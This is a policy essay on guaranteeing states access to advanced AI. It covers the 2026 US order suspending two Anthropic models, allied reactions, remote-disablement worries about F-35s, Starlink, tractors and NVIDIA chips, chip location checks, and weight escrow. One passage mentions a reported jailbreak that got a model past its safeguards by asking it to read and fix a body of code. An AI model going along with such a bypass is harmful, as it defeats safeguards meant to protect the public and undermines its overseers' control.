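# Guaranteed Access to Advanced AI: Weight Escrow, Shared Control of Compute and the Power to Cut Off Supply

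## What an access guarantee must protect against

An access guarantee for advanced AI is a commitment that a state will keep the use of specified AI systems, or of the computing capacity to run them, as long as stated conditions hold. Companies in very few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build the most capable systems. A government elsewhere can buy access to those systems or fund a rival programme. It might also agree to limit its own programme in exchange for a promise of access, but the supplier can usually still cut off that access. In June 2026 a US Commerce Department order cut off users worldwide from two leading American models within a day.

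"Supplier" covers both the company that provides the AI and the state whose law governs that company. The two can want different things, as they did in June. The recipient is the party promised access, either a state or organisations within it.

### The bargain

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model to get answers or actions, which is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, so a state that uses AI but never trains a model still needs compute every day. Most users don't hold the weights and instead send requests to the company's servers through an application or an API, an interface that lets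 one program call another.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues describe a trade in which states accept limits in return for access. The countries that host the leading developers would commit to sharing benefits with other states, and those states would refrain from risky AI development or join common safety rules. One precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to contain the dangerous kind. A recipient might well come out ahead, since it would save the cost of a race it would probably lose. But Dennis and colleagues say the commitments have to be credible.

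A small calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Let A be the value to the recipient of lasting access, D the expected value of its own programme, L the value of what it has left after a cutoff, and p the probability that access lasts. The recipient should accept when

pA + (1 − p)L > D.

With invented values of 100 for A, 60 for D and 10 for L, p must exceed about 56 percent. If L rises to 50, p only has to exceed 20 percent. A guarantee can therefore work by making a cutoff less likely or by leaving the recipient better off if one happens, and the second can matter as much as the first.

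Accepting the bargain tends to lower L, because a state that lets its own laboratories run down and builds its public services around a foreign model has less to fall back on than before. Dennis and colleagues make the same point about benefit sharing in general, warning that a sudden withdrawal could leave recipients more vulnerable and dependent than they were at the start. The supplier wants assurance too. Dennis and colleagues also report that in some models of AI competition, sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard and so tempts the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

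### Three things to share

The recipient may get resources, access or money. Dennis and colleagues count compute, technical talent, data and information about training methods as resources. Access covers applications, APIs and models whose weights anyone may download, perhaps with subsidies or lower prices for poorer countries. Money covers shares of company profits or tax revenue. Their examples include the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits above a very high threshold.

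These forms differ in how well they survive a breakdown in relations. A country keeps the money it has received and the skills its engineers have learned, but neither gives it a frontier model if nobody will sell it one. Cloud compute, which a customer rents over the internet, is the easiest to take away. Dennis and colleagues list it as an advantage that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw this capacity as needed, but for a recipient worried about cutoff, it is a defect. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, which protects recipients but also makes open release the riskiest option for misuse. Every design for a guarantee has to deal with this conflict.

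Dennis and colleagues also give reasons not to rely on a promise alone. International commitments often lack robust enforcement, and governments have a poor record of keeping voluntary ones. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Access that begins on good terms can also become leverage. Once a country's economy and public services rely on a foreign model, the supplying state can threaten to revoke access unless the country adopts some policy. Dennis and colleagues propose "commitment and accountability mechanisms" but leave their design open. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that a leading state with geopolitical aims may regard the recipient's dependence as a benefit.

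### What a working model depends on

Access to a model involves at least six things that a recipient needs to keep it working, and different actors control them. One of these actors may be a custodian, a third party that holds weights or keys on behalf of others.

| What the recipient needs | What it is for | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They are the model itself | The company, or its home state by legal order, while the only copy sits on company servers; the host state of the data centre; a custodian that refuses to release its copy |
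| Chips | They run the model | The chip maker and its home state, for new chips and replacements; the host state of the data centre, by seizing or closing the site |
| Power | It keeps the chips and their cooling running | The host state of the data centre |
| Inference software | It loads the weights onto the chips and handles requests | The company, for its own serving code; the chip maker, for the low-level software; the home state of either |
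| Updates | They repair security flaws and keep the model competitive | The company and the chip maker; the home state of either |
| Valid keys or licences | They unlock an account, a file or a chip, or make the use lawful | The company, for accounts and usage licences; its home state, for export licences; a custodian, for decryption keys; the chip maker, for chips that need its approval |

When a customer reaches the model through an API, other people control all six, and a single refusal can cut off access. A state that runs its own copy in its own data centre controls more of them but still depends on foreigners for the rest. Chips are the hardest to replace. Dennis and colleagues point out that single companies control whole stages of chip production, such as ASML in lithography machines and NVIDIA in advanced chip design, and that Japan and the Netherlands have worked with the United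 States to enforce export controls.

The losses also differ in speed. A model stops at once if it loses power or a valid key, but if it only loses updates, it keeps running and slowly becomes less safe and less useful. The term "cutoff" covers all of these losses, whether they result from a legal order, a technical block or the end of support. "Kill switch" is a narrower term for a built-in way to deliberately disable a delivered product from a distance, which also worries buyers of fighter jets and tractors. Newspapers used the phrase freely in June 2026, although the US government didn't need a kill switch, because it sent a letter and a company turned off a service on its own servers.

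### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 only days earlier. The two are the same underlying model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic put Fable on general sale with safeguards and released Mythos, which had some safeguards lifted, to a restricted group. That group consisted of selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*.

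Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the government cited national security authorities and ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government used an export control, a type of rule that normally keeps sensitive goods and technology from going abroad. National Law Review calls it the first known American use of that power against a particular frontier model.

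The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* reports that to comply selectively, Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Many requests also come from a customer's internal tools or automated agents, which a foreign employee may be using indirectly. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

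Those cut off included organisations using Mythos to find flaws in critical infrastructure through Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* counts about 150 of them in more than fifteen countries, in sectors including energy, water, health and telecommunications. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) gives the same figure for an expansion that Anthropic had announced, so some of the 150 may not yet have had access. The European Union's case is clearer. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later.

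The letter gave no specific reason for the suspension. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays press reports of a somewhat different account from an unnamed official. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. If Anthropic's understanding is right, fixing the jailbreak should end the suspension, but if the official's account is right, the suspension will last until the government feels ready, and customers can do nothing to speed that up.

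Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It said that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users on such grounds, and said that the same standard, applied generally, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own safeguards, and its technical claims are harder to assess than its complaint about procedure. That complaint looks justified on the public record, because nobody has pointed to a published threshold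 or a formal test behind the order.

Supply resumed in stages. According to Chatham House, Anthropic said on 26 June that the government had allowed it to release Mythos 5 to a select group of "trusted" companies and agencies, all American. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the directive by letter on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide again on 1 July. By then, Anthropic was working with the government to widen access to Mythos, including for international partners. Axios reports that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access when it sees fit.

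### What allies asked for, and what they got

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met at Évian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June, days after the suspension began. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would themselves suffer if Washington could cut off access overnight, according to InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026). Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, attending as a guest, argued that democracies must have access to AI models to protect critical infrastructure. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's view, as summarised in Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7*, was that the episode showed the risk of relying on a few American firms.

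Macron's warning contains the argument that a cutoff drives customers away, so a supplier state that cares about its companies should hesitate to order one. The argument has some merit, but the commercial damage was just as foreseeable on 12 June, and officials who would not lose the sales themselves issued the order anyway.

The main proposal at Évian was a "trusted partners" scheme that would have been open to companies as well as countries. Representatives of several member countries raised it with Lutnick around the opening dinner, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) says the scheme was meant to strengthen cyber defences against rivals such as China. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, suggested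 a technical standards body and an evaluation forum led by the US. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that Macron expected progress within weeks. The summit ended without an agreement on the scheme, and Clubic adds that Washington turned down a request for a bilateral exemption.

Even a finished scheme might have guaranteed little. Trusted status determines who may enter, but it protects a member against cutoff only if the supplier also accepts limits on its power to remove that member. Nothing in the reports from Évian suggests that Washington offered to accept such limits. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, came closer to the issue when he told Axios that partners should take part in setting common controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

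The EU had a better chance to secure a guarantee a week later, because Washington wanted it to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply chain for AI, from critical minerals to chips. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* names Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates as early signatories after Washington announced the alliance in December 2025. The EU joined in late June, while the restrictions on Anthropic's models were still in force. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip export controls. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign and asked above all for a guarantee of future access to advanced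 American chips and AI models, but he did not get even an informal one.

On 13 October 2026, Reiners was still urging Washington to offer such a guarantee. The American AI Exports Program, through which the US government promotes AI exports by groups of companies, might one day include some assurance for buyers. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) lists financing support, preferential export licensing and help with securing deals among the programme's benefits, but cautions that its exact form is still unknown. Those benefits go to the sellers. A preferential licence makes a sale easier to start but gives the buyer no right to keep what it bought.

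### Coercion or haste

Many Europeans took the suspension as proof of American coercive power. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that it confirmed Europe's fears of a kill switch and further boosted the campaign for technological sovereignty, the ability to run essential technology without foreign permission. On this reading, the details of the jailbreak hardly matter, because the United States has now shown that it can cut off its allies, and both sides will know this in every later negotiation.

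Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks these fears are overblown. He sees a "kneejerk response" to an alleged jailbreak, in which the administration used export controls because it had no other tool available. If Washington wanted to pressure its allies, he argues, it could do so without making its own leading companies lose sales.

Reiners has the stronger argument about motive. The order affected American customers as well as foreign ones, and none of the accounts mentions a demand that an ally could have met to get the models back. Transformer likewise concludes that the government was trying to stop Fable's release for everyone and used export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by a full shutdown. The partial release of 26 June fits his reading less well, because officials began by restoring supply to Americans, while foreign users who had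 done nothing to cause the problem waited longer.

A recipient should take limited comfort from Reiners being right. A government that uses a cutoff as a threat has a reason to give warning and state its demands, and the recipient can bargain or retaliate. A hasty cutoff comes without warning or demands, and fear of retaliation does little to deter officials who are not thinking about foreigners. The recipient may also have no part in the dispute that leads to a cutoff. The administration and Anthropic had been in dispute for months. Chatham House recounts that the Department of War had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and that the two were in court. Transformer could not tell whether the order was motivated by concern for safety or dislike of the company. A hospital in Lyon or a water company in Osaka has no influence over such a dispute but can still lose access to AI because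 of it. An access guarantee therefore has to protect against cutoffs caused by haste, error or disputes between others, as well as those meant to apply pressure.

### Four tests

Any design for a guarantee has to answer four questions.

1. Who can stop supply? The number of states that sign a promise matters less than the number of actors who can each end access alone. In June one government department could, and the company that disagreed with it had to obey.

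2. How fast? The useful comparison is between the notice a recipient gets and the time it needs to move to something else. A week's warning may be ample for an office that drafts letters with a chatbot. It is very little for a power grid whose operators have built a model into their security monitoring.

3. On what grounds? A guarantee should state which events permit a cutoff, who judges whether they have happened, and whether the recipient can contest the finding before it loses access. Broad grounds such as "national security", with the supplier as sole judge, leave the supplier about as free as it would be with no guarantee.

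4. What does the recipient still have afterwards? This is the L of the earlier calculation. Customers who reached Fable through an API kept their own data and could turn to other models, most of them from companies under the same American jurisdiction. A state with its own copy of the weights, its own chips and its own power would have kept a working model, which would then have begun to age.

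## How buyers judge remote disablement: fighter jets, satellite terminals, tractors and AI chips

Owning chips protects a state only if the chips keep working after relations with the supplier worsen. Buyers of weapons and farm machinery have long worried that a seller might disable something it has already delivered. In 2025 the Chinese government raised the same worry about AI chips.

### Five ways to disable a delivered product

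| Method | How soon the product fails | What the owner can detect beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in off command | At once, or when the product next connects to a network | Very little, unless the owner can examine the hardware and all the code |
| Expiring licence | On the expiry date, if the supplier does not renew | Usually the date and the need to renew, from the contract or a test |
| Location or user block | At once, if the product works only through the supplier's network | The dependence on the network, but not the rules the supplier applies there |
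| Refusal of updates and data | Over weeks to years, as conditions change and flaws accumulate | Most of it, from the contract and from what the product regularly downloads |
| Refusal of spare parts | Over months to years, as parts wear out and stocks run down | Nearly all of it, since the owner can count its stock and its breakdowns |

A buyer can prepare for slow methods of disablement, such as withholding parts and repairs, by storing parts and training its own mechanics. Its best defence against a remote shutdown command is to keep the product disconnected from all outside networks. The owner of an AI data centre can do that with some inconvenience, but a satellite terminal is useless without its network. An expiring licence gives the owner advance warning, but the supplier can refuse each renewal.

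### The F-35

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter, and twenty countries have joined the programme that builds and supports it. In March 2025 the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain began asking whether it could also switch off its allies' jets. The rumour of a kill switch was older, as Trevithick and Rogoway (2025) point out in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, but the decision on Ukraine revived it.

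General Frederik Vansina, the Belgian chief of defence, said he had no indication that the F-35 could be disabled remotely. The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Lockheed Martin, which makes the jet, then referred journalists to the Belgian and Swiss statements. On 18 March the Pentagon's programme office said "There is no kill switch", and Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* repeats the denial. By that date, two allies had said publicly that they were reconsidering their fighter plans (Breaking Defense, 2025).

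The denials may well be true. Trevithick and Rogoway found no evidence of a dedicated switch, but they argue that Washington doesn't need one because it can stop supporting the jets. Before a flight, ground crews load a mission data file, which includes information on enemy air defences and helps the pilot follow a route where the jet is hard to detect. An American unit in the United States programs these files. The countries that use them pay for the work, but American policy forbids those countries to run their own tests outside the continental United States. The files reach the aircraft through ALIS, a computer network that also manages parts and maintenance, or through its successor, ODIN.

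Foreign air forces also can't do all their own F-35 repairs. Lockheed Martin keeps key rights to technical data, and many electronic components are sealed for export-control reasons and have to be sent to designated facilities. An air force that lost American support could keep some jets flying with stored spares and parts stripped from other aircraft, but those jets would be easier to find and shoot down. It could not do this for long, since even the American military has had trouble getting enough F-35 parts in peacetime.

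The Swiss statement dealt with electronic interference and legal consent, but not with the risk that an air force runs out of parts. Turkey's experience is a better guide to that risk. In 2019 the United States, with support from other partners, expelled Turkey from the programme, mainly because it had bought Russian S-400 air-defence missiles. Turkey never received jets it had already paid for, and Turkish companies that had made parts for years were removed from the supply chain.

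Israel is the only operator to have negotiated exemptions from much of this dependence. According to Trevithick and Rogoway, it is allowed to fly its jets outside the ALIS and ODIN network, install its own software and carry out the heaviest maintenance itself. It still gets spare parts from abroad, though it seems to have extra sources, and it is one of the countries that pay for the American mission-data unit. Israel could therefore probably keep its jets flying longer than other operators could after a break with Washington, but not indefinitely.

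Gizmodo's *The Pentagon denies the F-35 has a kill switch* reports that Canada's Mark Carney put his country's F-35 contract under review in March 2025, citing the geopolitical environment, and that Portugal's defence minister had voiced similar doubts. Neither mentioned a kill switch. Fortune's *Trump’s trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) links the buyers' unease to a broader fear that Washington could coerce them in a future conflict. The programme's history supports that fear much better than it supports the kill-switch rumour. Leaving the programme would also be slow, as Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

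### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Ukraine's army has relied on it since the Russian invasion of February 2022, and by April 2025 the country had received more than 50,000 terminals. SpaceX can refuse service to particular terminals or, through geofencing, to an area.

People often confuse two Starlink incidents from September 2022. In the one near Crimea, the evidence indicates that Musk declined to extend coverage but did not withdraw it. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk made this incident famous by saying that Musk had ordered engineers to disable coverage there before a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to turn it on. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

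Musk does appear to have withdrawn Starlink coverage around Kherson. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that he had instructed a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas Ukraine was trying to retake, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals on or around 30 September (republished by Insurance Journal, 2025). Drones lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, although Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate but did not identify an error.

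Several Ukrainians who lost service support the claim that there was an outage, though one remembered it lasting several hours and another several days. Musk's motive is less certain, but the three sources believed he feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a fear some American officials shared.

The soldiers who lost their connection could not tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or a decision made in California. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations. In July 2025 an internal software failure took Starlink down worldwide for several hours, and a Ukrainian commander reported that it was down along the entire front. To soldiers there, it would have looked much like the 2022 outage. A recipient who can't tell a deliberate cutoff from a malfunction will lose time looking for the fault and may not know whom to call.

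By then the Pentagon was paying for satellite coverage under a 2023 contract whose terms neither side disclosed, and Poland was paying the subscriptions for roughly half of Ukraine's terminals. Neither arrangement gave Ukraine a public promise that the service would continue.

In early 2026 SpaceX used the same control in Ukraine's favour. SpaceX doesn't sell Starlink in Russia, but according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), terminals had reached Russian troops through third countries, registered to front men. At the end of 2025 Russian forces began mounting them on drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the lines. Ukraine and SpaceX responded in two steps, according to The Insider. By 31 January 2026 they had blocked the signal to any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, which stopped fast drones from using Starlink. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, then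 announced that only terminals on an approved list would keep service. Soldiers registered their terminals through the army's battlefield software, and civilians through public service centres or the state's website.

Russian units reported mass disruption on 5 February. An adviser to Fedorov claimed that they had "lost all control", according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*. Ukrainian officials had good reason to exaggerate, and Reuters could not immediately determine how many terminals had stopped working. Two weeks later, Russia's defence ministry said that the loss had made no difference to its drone forces, a claim that angered pro-Russian war bloggers, according to blue News. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia’s quest to intensify the theater-wide battlefield air interdiction campaign* that the block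 was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines. The block seems clearly to have hurt Russian forces, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

The block also cut off Ukrainian units that had not registered in time, and UNN's *Starlink terminals on the whitelist are working* reports that officials updated the list only once a day. Previously, a terminal worked unless SpaceX had a reason to block it, but now it worked only if its owner was on the list. That change made misuse much harder, but it also meant that units that registered late could lose communications in battle. But Ukraine's government compiled the list that SpaceX applied, so it helped decide who stayed connected, a role it did not have in 2022.

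### The tractors from Melitopol

In spring 2022 Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and shipped some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya. Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, published by CNN, reports that the thieves could not use the machines when they arrived because someone had locked them remotely. Farm Equipment identifies the dealership as Agrotek, which lost 27 machines worth almost $5 million, and says GPS last located them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. The story was reported worldwide but comes from one unnamed Ukrainian businessman.

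Modern Farmer's *Russian Troops Reportedly Loot $5 Million of Farm Equipment* (2022) called the lock "finally, an ethical use" of Deere's security system. The joke depended on farmers' long-standing complaint that Deere used software to control who could repair the machines farmers had bought.

Lawful owners learned from the theft at Melitopol that a modern combine harvester can be shut down remotely after it leaves the dealer's yard, even in another country. The dealer there was also the victim, so nobody objected when the machines stopped. A farmer who has paid for a harvester is in a weaker position if the dealer or manufacturer can still shut it down, because he then depends on their honesty and the security of their computers. An accidental lock in harvest week does much the same damage as a deliberate one.

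### AI chips and the H20

A Chinese regulator raised the same suspicion about AI chips in the summer of 2025. NVIDIA had designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks", as Tang (2025) translates the phrase in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal security.

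According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had disclosed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) adds that the regulator asked for supporting documents as well as an explanation. The regulator also said that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. This was easy to verify, because in May members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require "security mechanisms" in advanced chips to prevent smuggling.

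NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors for remote control, then published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that hackers who learned to operate a built-in switch could disable chips in hospitals or air-traffic systems. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. NVIDIA compared a chip with a hardwired switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, but it accepted software that customers install and control themselves.

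This is a good argument against building a switch, but it gives a buyer no way to check that NVIDIA followed its own advice. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. The authorities also want customers for China's own chipmakers, so the notices don't prove that they believed the accusation.

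### Checking where a chip is

The American proposals are mainly about locating chips, because smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China through third countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method that times a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the signal took at most two milliseconds each way, so the chip can be at most 600 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. Using several servers narrows down the area.

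Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is in Shanghai, but it might not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the Malaysian border.

A location check supplies the information that a location block would need, though it doesn't disable anything itself. A buyer therefore has reason to ask what happens if a check fails or the supplier's government changes its list of acceptable places.

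The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026, though it was close. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to none in March, but accounts of what that version requires differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a statement by the bill's supporters that it would require location verification and a study of further safeguards. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the committee's version accepted companies' existing security practices and required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown.

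The Senate put the act into its version of the annual defence bill. In November the administration was discussing the bill's chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to keep the act in the final text, as had the last committee chairman whose consent they needed, but both houses still had to pass the bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* says the act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, and mentions no requirement for an off command.

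In December 2025, NVIDIA offered customers optional software to monitor their chips and repeated that its processors had no tracking hardware or kill switches. On 30 November 2026, before Congress had acted, it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer companies that rent out AI chips) would have to use the software, now named Fleet Intelligence, so that American officials could verify where the chips were. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will apply.

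NVIDIA can say it has kept its word, since customers install this software knowingly, and Martin notes that it is open source. But the customers who had to accept it no longer had the choice that NVIDIA had praised in 2025, and the change took less than a year.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a chip contains a hidden off command. The supplier then denies it. A supplier with nothing to hide will certainly say so, but one with a secret switch will nearly always say the same. If q is the buyer's first estimate and d the chance that a supplier with a switch would deny having it, the new estimate is

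q′ = qd / (qd + 1 − q).

If q is 10 percent and d is 95 percent, the denial lowers the estimate only to about 9.5 percent. If a public lie would be so damaging that half of the suppliers with a switch would stay silent instead, a denial lowers the estimate to about 5 percent. An inspection that would detect four out of five switches, and finds none, lowers it from 10 percent to about 2 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a buyer should care more about access to the product than about how firmly the supplier denies having a switch.

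Such access is hard to get. An advanced chip contains billions of transistors, and the maker can replace its low-level software through updates, so even a thorough inspection shows only how the chip works that day. The maker's signing keys are a more serious form of the same problem, because they determine which software the chip will accept.

Denials also tend to be narrow. The F-35 programme office denied that the jet has a kill switch, but the likelier danger was losing the supply of parts and data. A buyer learns more by asking the supplier to list everything the product needs from outside to keep working, and then running it for some months without those things. Israel's exemptions are worth more than the programme office's assurance because the Israeli air force can test them every day.

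### Whether commercial interest is protection enough

Macron's argument that a cutoff would hurt American companies applies to delivered equipment too. NVIDIA warned in its statement that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". A supplier can also use its influence to protect exports. In 2025 NVIDIA led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed from the defence bill a measure that would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips. A foreign customer could reasonably have seen NVIDIA as an ally in Washington.

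By December 2026 that ally had become much less dependable. Under growing scrutiny over smuggling, NVIDIA now supported export limits and had stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to ship there. It told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. The company still wanted to make money, but it now had more to fear from Congress than from disappointed customers abroad. New American rules also affected lawful buyers, requiring export licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a company that sells NVIDIA equipment in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced an entirely new layer of compliance.

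The people who order a cutoff may not be the ones who lose the sales, as in June 2026. The US government expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme although Turkey was a paying customer and a supplier of parts. Musk, by contrast, controlled the company whose service he reportedly cut, but he had little reason to fear that Ukraine would go elsewhere. As late as July 2025, an analyst at the consultancy Novaspace told Reuters that no existing system could replace Starlink. A seller's commercial interest therefore protects a buyer least when the buyer has no alternative, which is also when a cutoff would do the most harm.

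Some governments have responded by paying for alternatives. Taiwan is developing its own satellite network, and Poland uses several military and commercial systems alongside Starlink, a mix its officials admit is expensive. Radosław Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister, said in April 2025 that a country at peace wants the best product at the best price, but "in wartime, you want redundancy."

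## Holding model weights in escrow: custodians, contents and release triggers

Customers who lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 had no copy of either model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy either. Escrow would give such users a conditional claim to a copy. A custodian keeps the weights private until an agreed event, the release trigger, occurs, and must then hand them over.

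### Ordinary software escrow

Companies have long used escrow to protect themselves against software vendors that fail. A business that buys a program usually gets a version its computers can run but its programmers can't easily read or change, so it would struggle to repair the program if the vendor closed. The vendor therefore deposits the source code, which programmers can read, with an escrow agent, and the customer may claim it under stated conditions. Codekeeper, which sells escrow services, uses the same three-party contract for AI. The contract sets out what the vendor deposits, how often the vendor updates the deposit and when the agent may release it.

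A deposit is worth little until somebody checks it. In the simplest check, the agent confirms that the files are present and readable. In a thorough one, engineers build the program from the deposited code on a clean machine and compare it with the product the customer uses.

Contracts commonly allow release if the vendor becomes insolvent, stops trading or fails to support the product. The customer files a claim, and the vendor has a fixed period to object. If the vendor objects, the custodian usually keeps the files until an arbitrator or court decides. After release, the customer's licence normally lets it maintain the software for its own use but not sell it. Release on insolvency can fail because the law in several countries restricts clauses that take effect merely because a party has gone bankrupt. Lawyers therefore often write the licence to begin when the parties sign, but let the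 customer use it only after release.

All this assumes that the vendor has failed or lost interest. In a political cutoff, the vendor may be financially healthy and eager to keep the customer, but a government forbids it from doing so.

### Microsoft's copy in Switzerland

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to store back-up copies of its code "in a secure repository in Switzerland" and to give its European partners the legal rights to access and use the code if a court ever required Microsoft to suspend services. It named two partners that run data centres on Microsoft technology: Bleu, a French joint venture of Capgemini and Orange, and Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP. The promise gives no government or customer a right to claim the code, so a ministry that lost its service would need a partner willing and able to take it over.

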